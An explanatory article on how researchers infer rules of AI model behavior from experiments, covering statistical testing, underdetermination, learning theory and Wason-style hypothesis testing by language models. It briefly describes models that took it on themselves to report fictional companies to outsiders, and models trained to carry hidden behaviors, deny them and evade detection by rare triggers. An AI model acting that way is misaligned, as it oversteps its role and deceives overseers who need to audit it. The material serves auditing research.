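# Inferring rules of AI model behavior from input-output experiments, and how spurious rules arise

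## What a behavioral rule is and how programs search for one

Behavior discovery is the search for general patterns in what an AI model does. A researcher or a program sends the model inputs, collects its outputs, and tries to state a pattern that will also hold for untested inputs. Some patterns are stylistic, such as a tendency to give long answers. Others, such as flattery or deception, worry developers more. These tendencies emerge from training on enormous amounts of text and aren't programmed line by line, so researchers usually learn about them by experiment.

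The target model is the model under study. The discovery agent is the program that proposes patterns in the target model's behavior and sometimes picks the experiments. It is usually a language model too.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the target model as a function that takes an input, such as a prompt, and returns an output, such as a text or an image. The function is random. A language model builds its answer by drawing one piece at a time from a set of weighted options, so the same request for a ratatouille recipe may produce 380 words the first time and 430 the second. The prompt determines a probability distribution over outputs, and each answer is one draw from it.

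A behavioral rule is a general statement that links a kind of input to the distribution of the target model's outputs, and so predicts outputs not yet seen. "More than 20% of the model's summaries of famous novels run past 100 words" is a behavioral rule. It covers every request for such a summary, including the ones no experimenter has thought of. That means chance enters twice, once in the choice of a prompt from the class and once in the answer to that prompt. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, write this down for a class c of related prompts x and outputs y:

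p(y | c) = the average of p(y | x) over all prompts x in c, each with equal weight.

Adding prompts to the class, or giving some of them more weight, changes the distribution and can make a true rule false.

A rule also needs a property of the output that people agree on how to measure. Word count is easy to agree on, but most other properties of text are not. *Beyond One Output* (2026) found this disagreement among people who work with model outputs. One participant wondered whether stories with many different plots are "similar" if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Participants needed to see anywhere from a handful to hundreds of outputs before they trusted their impression.

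### Rules, instances and causes

A single input with its output is an instance. Madras and colleagues use two terms from safety testing to distinguish instances from rules: a failure case is one prompt that made the model misbehave, and a failure mode is a pattern that predicts when it will. An instance can suggest a rule but does not establish one. Even if a model has no tendency either way, its French ratatouille recipe will be the longer one about half the time.

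Two tools from Anthropic differ in this way. Petri uses an automated agent to explore a target model in long simulated conversations and returns transcripts worth reading. Bloom measures how often a behavior occurs once a researcher has described it. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested the second tool on models that hidden instructions had given ten odd traits, comparing each with the same model without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine traits. It failed to do so for self-promotion, because the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Someone who read only the altered model's transcripts would have found many real instances of self-promotion and could easily have concluded that the instructions had caused it.

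A rule is also a weaker claim than a statement about causes. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from human writing. Its program found that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's. Family may matter more to the women who wrote them, or women may mention people of every kind more often. The rule is true in either case. Similarly, a longer French recipe might contain extra steps or the same steps in more words.

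To find what causes a behavior, an experimenter has to change one thing and keep everything else the same. Anthropic did this after Petri found models that, when acting as agents in a fictional company, tried to report the company's wrongdoing to outsiders. The researchers removed one element of the scenario at a time. The rate of reporting consistently depended on how much autonomy the model had, whether the company's leaders were complicit and how serious the wrongdoing was. Some models even tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy, which is evidence against the natural guess that they act to prevent harm.

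### The discovery loop

Nearly every search for behavioral rules goes through the same steps, whoever carries them out:

1. Propose a rule, for instance that the target model's ratatouille recipes are longer in French than in English.
2. Choose inputs. Here that means a set of requests for ratatouille, each in an English and a French version.
3. Sample outputs by sending the requests to the target model.
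4. Score the outputs. A few lines of code can count words. For tone or honesty, the experimenter needs human readers or a judge model, a language model that labels or grades outputs.
5. Decide whether the scores support the rule, count against it, or leave the matter open until there is more data.
6. Report the rules that survived.

It is a loop because the result of step 5 usually shapes the next proposal.

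Either a person or a language model can do every step here except produce the target model's answers. With Bloom, a person describes the behavior, and language models invent the scenarios, play them out with the target model and grade the transcripts. Petri's users write short instructions about what to investigate, then read the transcripts that the judge model scored as most concerning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) automates even more. Its agent receives a target model with an unknown hidden behavior and chooses its own questions. Once it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it must narrow its findings to ten predictions.

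Madras and colleagues also have language models carry out most steps of their search method, DISCO, but they limit the information each model call receives. One call picks a rule to test. Another sets the statistical test, the baseline and the direction of the effect before any prompts exist. The call that writes the prompts receives only the task, the rule, the number of prompts wanted and the prompts already used. If it also received the earlier answers, it could drift toward prompts that favor the rule.

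The systems differ most in step 5. In many agents, the language model reads its own log and lists what it appears to have found, instead of deciding by calculation.

### Testing the recipe rule

The recipe example is a task from Madras and colleagues, whose agents had to find dishes for which a Gemini model writes more words in French than in English, but the numbers below are invented.

Suppose an experimenter writes 100 different requests for a ratatouille recipe, each in both English and French, and counts the words in the model's 200 answers. In 62 of the 100 pairs, the answer to the French version is longer. Let θ be the share of all such pairs, including those nobody has tried, in which the French answer is longer. The rule is that θ is above 50%. The null hypothesis, the statement that the claimed pattern is absent, is that θ is 50% or less.

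A model with no such tendency could also produce a count of 62. If θ is exactly 50%, each pair is a fair coin toss, and the count will vary between experiments even if the model stays the same (sampling variation). For 100 tosses the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, and about 96% of experiments will give a count from 40 to 60, so 62 is unusual but not extremely rare.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Adding up the chances of 62, 63 and so on up to 100 heads in 100 fair tosses gives p = 0.0105, or about 1 in 95. This calculation assumes that the rule is false, so it doesn't give the probability that the rule is false, although people often misread it as a 1% chance of that. The probability that the rule is true also depends on how plausible the rule was beforehand and how many other dishes the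 experimenter tried before ratatouille.

Many experimenters accept a rule when p is at most 0.05. With 100 pairs, that takes at least 59 longer French recipes. A fair coin reaches 59 in 4.4% of experiments, and each time it does, the experimenter reports a pattern that does not exist. That is a false positive. The opposite mistake is to miss a pattern that is there, and the chance of avoiding it is the test's power. Power depends on the size of the effect and on the amount of data:

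| Pairs tested | Longer French recipes needed | False positives if θ = 50% | Power if θ = 60% | Power if θ = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 13% | 42% |
| 100 | 59 | 4.4% | 62% | 99% |
| 400 | 217 | 4.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With 20 pairs, an experimenter will usually miss a tendency as strong as 60 to 40, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is absent.

All these figures assume that each pair is drawn independently from the class. A hundred pairs made by sending ten wordings ten times each give less information about ratatouille requests in general than a hundred independent pairs would. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 test scenarios five times and found that some produced the behavior almost every time, some almost never, and the rest varied widely between runs. An experimenter who happens to pick ten wordings that almost always produce the behavior will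 get a consistent but misleading result.

The choice of null hypothesis matters as much as the arithmetic. In the real task the baseline was 10% rather than 50%, because the target model's English recipes are usually longer than its French ones. Against that baseline, 16 longer French recipes in 100 are enough for p = 0.04. The agent can then correctly report a discovery about a dish even though the French recipe is shorter in more than four out of five pairs. A reader who sees only "longer in French for ratatouille", without the 10% baseline, will wrongly conclude that the French recipes for ratatouille are usually longer.

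### From describing texts to auditing models

The first programs of this kind described differences between collections of text. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, showed the language model GPT-3 five samples from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence about how they differ. After 60 such proposals, a second model checked each one on 400 random pairs of texts and kept the best five. The authors tried this on 54 datasets for which people had already written descriptions. A mid-sized GPT-3 working alone came close to the human description 7% of the time. Extra training and the checking step raised that to 61%, and a larger model reached 76%. If the two collections hold the outputs of two AI models, the resulting description is a candidate behavioral rule. (The authors also had in mind describing what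 makes a single neuron in a network respond.)

In late 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues automated a different step by having a language model write test questions for behaviors that people had named. One of the resulting collections of "model-written evaluations", which Pope and colleagues reused in 2026, has 135 categories of behavior with 1,000 statements in each.

The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues added a safeguard by splitting every collection in half, proposing descriptions from one half and reserving the other for the final test. It produced 3,296 findings on 675 problems. Human checking was expensive, so the researchers tested 21 of the findings and kept 13. They chose those 21 partly because the findings looked likely to pass, so the other 3,275 may well have a lower success rate.

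Agents that run the whole loop arrived in 2025. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) presented three in July, one of which uncovered a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Petri followed in October and was first tried on 14 leading models. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bloom came out in December, and *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) added 70 scenarios in January.

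By February 2026 there was a benchmark for such agents. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and to deny having it. With ordinary chat access, their agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% when the agent had a tool that used a second model to write many varied prompts for the target to continue. But a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten predictions was right, even if the other nine were made up. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents find a true rule, but not how many false ones they report.

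### Two ways for a rule to be wrong

To find false rules, Madras and colleagues took the rules that various agents had reported without any statistical test and checked each with 100 new queries. On the recipe task, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as both agent and target, a method that only asked the target model to describe its own habits produced an average of 7.5 rules per run, of which 1.0 passed. An agent that ran experiments and kept a research log also reported 7.5, of which 4.3 passed.

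Some rules that failed were true, since 100 queries can miss a weak pattern. With some allowance for this, an estimated 95% of the first method's rules were false, as were 19% of the second's, even on a task as simple as counting words.

Some of these rules were noise. The French recipes happened to run long in one sample but not in the next. More data fixes this problem. If θ is really 50%, chance may produce 62 in 100, but it will not produce 620 in 1,000.

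Other rules describe a real pattern, but one that holds only for the kinds of inputs the experimenter tried, while the rule covers many more. Both kinds are spurious regularities, patterns that appear in the collected data but do not hold for new data from the situations the rule is supposed to cover. The second kind is harder to catch because more data from similar prompts will confirm it. Madras and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own check. The same language model wrote the prompts for both the search and the check, so a rule may not hold for prompts written differently.

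Language models differ in the test prompts they write. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political test questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned toward the Democrats more than any other model's. Pope and colleagues measured how well rules hold outside the topic where they were found. They compared a model with a copy in which researchers had edited some stored facts, looking for differences within one topic at a time. A judge model then used each confirmed rule to tell the two models' answers apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the rules averaged 0.63 on new prompts from their own topic and 0.57 on other topics, so the margin over guessing fell by nearly half.

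The recipe rule has this kind of gap. The instructions in the real task let the agent ask for the French recipe in either French or English. A thousand requests written in French could settle what happens in that case and still leave open what happens when the request is in English.

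## Why the same answers always fit more than one rule

An experimenter studying recipe length might always write the request in the language of the recipe, asking for French recipes in French and English ones in English. Suppose for simplicity that every answer is either long or short, and that the target model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The French recipes come out long and the English ones short. Four rules fit this result. The model may write a long recipe when the recipe is in French, when the request is in French, when either is, or only when both are. The rules predict different lengths when the request is in one language and the recipe is in the other, and the experimenter hasn't sent any such requests.

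This is called underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. More matched requests would still fit all four rules. Two mixed requests would be enough to distinguish the four, but prompts differ in countless other ways that the experiment has not covered.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a prompt has four yes/no properties: whether the request is in French, whether the recipe should be in French, whether the dish is a dessert, and whether the request gives a number of servings. These make 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A deterministic rule assigns "long" or "short" to each combination, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Each new combination the experimenter observes halves the number of rules that fit. After 10 of the 16, 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit.

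Of the 64 rules that fit the ten observations, 32 predict a long answer and 32 a short one for each of the six untested combinations. The ten observations alone therefore give no information about the eleventh. Anyone who predicts it must already prefer some of the rules to others.

Real prompts have far more than four properties. With ten there are 1,024 combinations, and after an experimenter tests 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ rules (about 16.8 million) still fit the results. Unrecorded properties also increase the number of rules that fit. If recipe length also depends on whether the request contains "please", the original 16 combinations become 32, the ten observations cover only ten of those, and about 4.2 million rules fit. A real target model's answers also vary, so each combination takes many samples.

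### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to tell contrived rules from natural ones, which we would need to do to discard the contrived ones. His "new riddle of induction", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* presents it, begins with a made-up word, "grue". For a chosen future time t, an object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

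An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first examined after t, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

Goodman argued that we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a date and green's does not, since which definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. People who grew up with the words grue and bleen would have to mention a date to define green, as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". The two languages are symmetric, so neither grammar nor meaning shows which one is right for induction.

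The recipe example has the same symmetry, though its properties are ordinary. One experimenter describes each prompt by the language of the request and the language of the recipe. Another records the language of the request and whether the two languages match. Their descriptions contain the same information, but the first experimenter can state a simple rule, "long when the recipe is in French". The second has to state the same rule more clumsily, as "long when the request is in French and the languages match, or when the request is in English and they don't".

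Goodman's own solution was entrenchment: when two hypotheses have the same record, people should choose the one whose words have been used more in past predictions. People have made many predictions with "green", both successful and unsuccessful, and almost none with "grue". This describes how people choose their terms, but it doesn't guarantee that their predictions will be true. Entrenchment also helps less with AI models than with emeralds, because words such as "honest" or "flattering" have a long history in predictions about people but a much shorter one in predictions about language models. Rules that include a date also aren't far-fetched for AI models, since a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight.

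### Machines with hidden states

In 1956 Edward F. Moore proved a related result about finite-state machines. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states, and a fixed table determines its output and next state after each input. An experimenter can see the inputs and outputs but not the states. Moore's theorem says that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, even though some further experiment could tell them apart (quoted in Fields, 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*).

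The proof starts from the table of states and moves that one can reconstruct from a finite experiment. This table may describe the whole machine or only the part of a larger machine that the experiment reached. As Fields puts it, observations can set a lower bound on the number of states but never an upper one.

Moore's conclusion concerned "a completely unknown machine", and engineers avoid it by making assumptions about the machine. In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis consider a tester who has a machine's full design and wants to check whether a black box matches it. The design must allow a path from every state to every other and contain no duplicate states. The black box must not change during the test, must take the same inputs as the design, and must have no more states. Without this last assumption, a test of any length might never reach the faulty part. With all of these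 assumptions, a finite test can show whether the box matches the design. If the box also has a reliable reset button, the required test length grows in proportion to pn³ in the worst case, where p is the number of inputs and n the number of states. For 10 inputs and 100 states, that is on the order of 10 million steps.

Starting a new chat resets a language model fairly well, provided that the product keeps no memory between chats. The other assumptions hold less well. There is no design to compare the model with, and the version behind a product may change in the middle of a study. A bound exists, but it is too large to be useful, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

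Moore's theorem means only that experiments aren't guaranteed to identify a machine. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Automata, experiments with* notes that no algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, but experiments can still identify a large share of these machines.

The hardest machines work like combination locks, giving the same output until someone enters exactly the right sequence. Yannakakis (2006) credits Moore with the result that, for a lock with d possible inputs and n states, an experimenter who knows n and the machine's general layout must still try all dⁿ⁻¹ combinations in the worst case. With two buttons and 21 states, that is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If the lock clicked after every correct press, 20 tries would be enough. Some hidden behaviors in AI models may give a similar signal by appearing in a weaker form when the prompt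 is nearly right, but an experimenter who relies on this is making an assumption about the target model.

### Evidence without end, and a teacher who corrects mistakes

E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve with endless evidence. At each step the learner receives one more piece of information and guesses again. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, the guess is right and never changes. Gold called this identification in the limit. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) illustrates it with a game in which a teacher reveals members of a secret set of numbers but never tells the learner whether a guess is right. After seeing 6, 18 and 60, the learner guesses the multiples of 6, then switches to the even numbers when the teacher reveals 14.

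Gold's results depend on the kind of evidence the learner gets. His 1967 abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, distinguishes a "text", which contains only members of the language, from an "informant", which also identifies non-members. A learner with an informant can identify any language in the very broad class of context-sensitive languages, but no learner can identify every regular language from a text, even though regular languages are simple enough for finite-state machines to recognize.

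The problem with learning from texts is overgeneralization. Suppose the candidates are every finite set and one infinite set. To identify the infinite set, a learner must settle on it for good after finitely many examples. But those examples also form a finite set, which is one of the candidates. If that finite set is the true one, the teacher can repeat the examples forever, and the learner will wrongly stay with the infinite set.

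An auditor who saves only the transcripts in which a model misbehaved is learning from positive examples alone, known in learning theory as a "text". A folder of flattering answers about users' poems fits both "the model flatters people who show it poems" and "the model flatters everyone". Only a conversation in which the model could have flattered someone but didn't can refute the broader rule.

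An experimenter who can send any input is better off. Shafer points out that the same framework covers functions, if each input together with its output counts as one example. Suppose a numbered list of deterministic rules contains the true one. The experimenter works through every possible input, always guessing the first rule on the list that fits all the results so far. Each wrong rule ahead of the true one eventually fails, so after a finite number of inputs the guess is right and stays right. But the experimenter can never know that this has happened.

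The computer scientist Dana Angluin gave the learner a more helpful teacher, who answers two kinds of question. The learner can ask whether a particular item belongs to the set (a membership query) or whether a proposed rule is exactly right (an equivalence query). If the rule is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explains that Angluin's L* algorithm can learn any regular language exactly by using both kinds of query. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, the number of queries is only polynomial in the size of the smallest machine for the language and of the counterexamples. Membership queries alone are never enough, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers.

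Sending a prompt to a target model amounts to a membership query. Nobody can answer the equivalence query.

### A trigger that random inputs miss

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proposed testing a rule on random examples as a partial substitute for the teacher. A rule that is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs passes q independent random checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^q.

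The same formula applies to hidden behaviors. If a behavior occurs on a share r of inputs, the probability that none of N independent random inputs will show it is (1 − r)^N. An experimenter who tries 300 inputs has a 4.9% chance of missing a behavior that occurs on one input in 100, a 74% chance if it occurs on one in 1,000, and a 97% chance if it occurs on one in 10,000.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the behavior's frequency. Setting (1 − r)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives r = 0.99%, so after 300 clean runs the 95% upper bound is about 1%. If the true frequency were higher, the behavior would have appeared in at least 95% of such experiments. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

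The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the 300 tested. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular string of 20 zeros and ones. Three hundred random strings of that length will miss it 99.97% of the time, but a user who knows the string can produce the behavior in every chat. The share r is about one in a million for the experimenter's inputs and 100% for this user's, and the experimenter can't estimate the second number from the clean runs.

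Choosing the strings more cleverly doesn't help. Angluin proved this by imagining an opponent who hasn't yet decided which string is the secret one. Whenever the learner asks about a string, the opponent says no and crosses it off. The answers so far fit every string still on the list, so the learner must keep asking until only one is left. That takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries for strings of n bits, or 1,048,575 when n is 20. Equivalence queries don't reduce this number if the learner may propose only one string at a time.

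### What narrows the field

In practice, people usually settle on a rule after far fewer than a million tests because they exclude most of the candidate rules before testing.

Experimenters may restrict the class of rules they consider. In the example with 65,536 rules, suppose they assume that recipe length depends on at most one of the four properties. This leaves only ten rules: each property or its opposite, plus "always long" and "always short". Any two of these disagree on at least 8 of the 16 combinations, so at most one can fit the ten observations. If none fits, the assumption was wrong. If one fits, the assumption may still be wrong, because 63 of the rules excluded in advance fit the observations equally well and differ only on the six untested combinations.

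*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the study of AI models' internal workings, recommends that researchers report such restrictions, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as "an assumption rather than a finding". It likewise treats simplicity as a legitimate preference that the researcher adds to the data. This preference has served science well, but which rule is simplest can depend on the vocabulary, as the two descriptions of the recipe prompts show. A model trained on an enormous amount of text also need not follow simple rules.

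The experimenter can also assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. If the six combinations went untested because users rarely write such prompts, they hardly matter, but the assumption fails if the experimenter didn't think of them.

Inferring a rule always requires some assumptions. Even treating all 65,536 rules as equally likely is an assumption, and a strange one. Anyone who held it could test 15 combinations, find a perfect pattern, and still have to give even odds to either answer on the sixteenth.

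### Underspecification and overdetermination

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind would determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of AI models. A researcher defines the task by choosing a set of questions about the system, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest average error over those questions. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

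The paper distinguishes two reasons why a task may not be identifiable. The first, underspecification, occurs when the questions put to the system don't settle which explanation is right, as with the matched recipe requests. The paper describes this as a basic limit on all methods that study only inputs and outputs, and its main remedy is to restrict the class of explanations. The second, overdetermination, is a property of the system itself and occurs when several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behavior. The remedy is to ask richer questions, above all by intervening on parts of the system.

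The paper illustrates overdetermination with a small system that receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. To find which parts are responsible, a researcher switches the others off by setting them to 0. The output still equals X when only A is left on, and also when only B is. So "A does it", "B does it" and "A and B do it" all fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out only the last, and A and B are so alike that nobody could reasonably prefer one over the other.

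Forcing A to 1 makes the real system output 1 whatever the input is. The explanation "B does it" predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 refutes "A does it" in the same way, so only the explanation with both parts is left. The right interventions were obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network, where backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, is an open problem.

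Overdetermination can also mislead someone who works only with prompts. Suppose the true recipe rule is that the answer is long if either the request or the recipe is in French. If an experimenter starts with a French request for a French recipe and changes only the request to English, the answer stays long. Changing only the recipe to English has the same result. Removing one element at a time, as Anthropic did with its whistleblowing scenarios, would therefore suggest that neither the request's language nor the recipe's matters, even though French in either one is enough to make the answer long. The answer gets shorter only if the experimenter changes both at once.

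### Is it enough to predict well?

Many researchers would reply that a behavioral rule only has to predict well enough for a stated purpose, so they don't need to find the one true rule.

This view has a lot of merit. Fields stresses that Moore's theorem leaves scientists free to build models and plan experiments with them. It rules out only the claim that a model is complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, and points out that an ordinary benchmark addresses an identifiable question, namely how well a system does on a particular distribution of tasks by a particular measure. Someone who will only send matched requests can use any of the four recipe rules from the start of this section, since they all make the same predictions for those requests.

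The reply gets weaker once somebody acts on the rule. Suppose a cooking website wants shorter French recipes, so its staff write their requests in English but still ask for recipes in French. This will work if the language of the request makes the answers long, but not if the language of the recipe does. Both rules predicted perfectly when the request and recipe were in the same language, so the staff had no reason to expect one result over the other.

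Requiring a learner only to be probably and approximately right also fails for rare but important behaviors. Angluin describes a learner looking for one secret string under this standard. The learner draws enough random strings to have seen, with high probability, all the common ones. If the secret string isn't among them, the learner may name any string that hasn't come up. The answer is usually wrong, but it meets the standard because it misclassifies only the secret string and the one named, and both hardly ever occur. That is good enough for estimating how often ordinary users will run into the behavior, but useless to an auditor who wants to know whether someone could trigger it on purpose.

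A rule's stated purpose therefore has to include the inputs the rule will be used on. Developers can seldom specify those inputs in advance, because users write the prompts and some look for prompts that break the rule.

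## Experiments that could prove the rule wrong

Several rules usually fit the answers an experimenter already has. The most informative next prompt is one for which those rules predict different answers, but people tend to choose prompts that suit the rule they favor. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason designed a task in which this habit leads people to the wrong rule.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers (triples) and their reason for choosing each one, and Wason told them whether each triple fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, he said so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

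The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most students guessed a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tested it with triples like 8, 10, 12. Every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so Wason always said yes. A student could test hundreds of them, growing more confident each time, and never learn that 1, 2, 50 also fits.

Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule first, and one announced none. Those 22 had written an average of 3.7 triples before announcing, while the successful six had written 8. Wason also checked whether each triple agreed with the reasons the student had given. The average ratio of triples that disagreed to triples that agreed was 1.79 for the successful six and 0.24 for the 22. In more than half of the cases where Wason rejected a rule, the student's next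 triple still fit that rule.

To refute the rule "up by two", a student needs a triple that the rule excludes but Wason accepts, such as 1, 2, 50. As Wason pointed out, the triple 6, 4, 2 breaks "up by two" but also breaks the true rule. He would say no to it, as the student's rule predicts, so the test wouldn't refute that rule.

### Positive and negative tests

Wason's task became a standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of this supposed bias is a general habit of positive testing, which means examining cases where the hypothesis predicts the property of interest. A negative test examines a case where the hypothesis predicts the property's absence. Either kind of test can refute a hypothesis, but which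 one will do so depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule, which the experimenter doesn't know in advance.

Wason had deliberately picked a true rule broader than the ones that come to mind, so only negative tests could expose the mistake. If his rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "up by two" would have been too broad. Negative tests would then have been useless, because any triple that doesn't go up by two also breaks his rule, but the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have refuted the guess.

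The same cases arise with recipes. Suppose again that every answer is either long or short and that the same prompt always gets the same answer. Suppose also that the target model writes a long recipe exactly when the recipe is in French. An experimenter might hold any of four wrong rules:

| Experimenter's rule: long exactly when... | Relation to the true rule | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
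|---|---|---|---|
| the request and the recipe are both in French | too narrow | none | English request for a French recipe (long) |
| the request or the recipe is in French | too broad | French request for an English recipe (short) | none |
| the request is in French | partly overlapping | French request for an English recipe (short) | English request for a French recipe (long) |
| the request is in French and the recipe in English | no overlap | French request for an English recipe (short) | any request for a French recipe (long) |

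Running both positive and negative tests does not guarantee that an experimenter will refute a false rule. An experimenter who always writes the request in the language of the recipe runs both kinds of test on the first three rules and refutes none of them.

Klayman and Ha require an exact match, so a rule is wrong if it misses cases or includes cases it shouldn't. Many behavioral rules are weaker. "When the recipe is in French, the answer is long" doesn't cover English recipes, so only positive tests can refute it. Readers often also assume that French is the reason for the length, or that only French recipes get long answers, and testing those claims requires negative tests.

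Klayman and Ha also defend positive testing as a good default in many realistic situations, such as when the behavior is rare. Suppose a behavior occurs on 1% of prompts, and the experimenter's rule also covers 1% of prompts but is right about only half of them. A randomly chosen positive test has a 50% chance of refuting the rule. A random negative test has only about a 0.5% chance, because the cases the rule misses are scattered among the other 99% of prompts. Negative tests are more useful when the prompt falls just outside the rule, such as an English request for a French recipe.

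Wason never gave a wrong answer, so a single yes could refute a rule. A target model's answers vary, so refuting a rule about its behavior usually requires collecting a batch of answers to each prompt and comparing rates.

### Language models as investigators

A discovery agent that chooses its own experiments can make the same mistake as Wason's students. Two studies from 2026 tested for this by giving language models versions of his task.

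In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had each model play 80 games. Each game began with a triple of numbers that fit the hidden rule and at least three others. The triple −9, 55, −71, for example, has only odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and includes a multiple of 3. For 45 rounds, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a new triple, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers called a test compatible if the triple fit the model's latest guess and incompatible if it didn't.

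The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and three sizes of Qwen3, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. The three Qwen3 models played both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which brings the paper's count to eleven. Under plain instructions, all eleven ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones, and the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

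Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but the ratio doesn't fully explain their success. Turning on reasoning raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models even though it lowered their ratios. For the largest, the success rate rose from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The researchers then added instructions that had helped people with Wason's task. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the previous triple and try a triple with the opposite feature. "Dual goal" replaces yes and no with two made-up labels, DAX and MED, and asks for a rule for each. Klayman and Ha had discussed an earlier version of "Dual goal", in which people ran even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the task more often. The people in that version treated MED as a second rule and ran positive tests of it, which were in effect negative tests of the DAX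 rule.

These instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% in the six sets of games played with reasoning. In the five sets played without reasoning, "think in opposites" raised success by about 6 percentage points and "dual goal" lowered it by 6. The instructions also made most of the reasoning models write more before answering, so better tests may not account for the whole gain.

Jhaveri and colleagues followed Wason in treating compatible tests as a sign of bias, reasoning that their hidden rules were generally broad. But some were narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and a compatible test can refute a guess broader than the rule. In June, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) addressed this problem in *FALSIFYBENCH* by designing games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow and recording how each later guess related to the true rule.

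The hidden rules were categories such as "animal" or "food", and the three starting examples came from a smaller category inside the hidden one. The model had 20 turns to find the hidden category. If the hidden category is "animal" and the examples are all vertebrates, the model may guess "vertebrates" and test a salmon, an eagle and a frog. These fit the hidden category, as any vertebrate would, so they can't refute the guess. An ant, a snail and an octopus would refute it, because they also fit the hidden category but aren't vertebrates. A chair, a spoon and a hammer wouldn't, because they fit neither category.

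Twelve models released between January 2025 and early 2026 played 100 games each: GPT-5.2-Chat, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, two GPT-OSS models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate, at 75%, and GPT-5 nano had the lowest, at 12%. Models with a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78). The share was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models without reasoning.

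The games were designed to reward negative tests, so this correlation is not an argument against positive tests in general. It could also arise if stronger models are better at everything. Comparing games played by the same model helps with this second problem. GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were 20% positive in the games it won and 50% positive in the games it lost. But some games are harder than others, and difficulty may affect both how a model tests and whether it wins.

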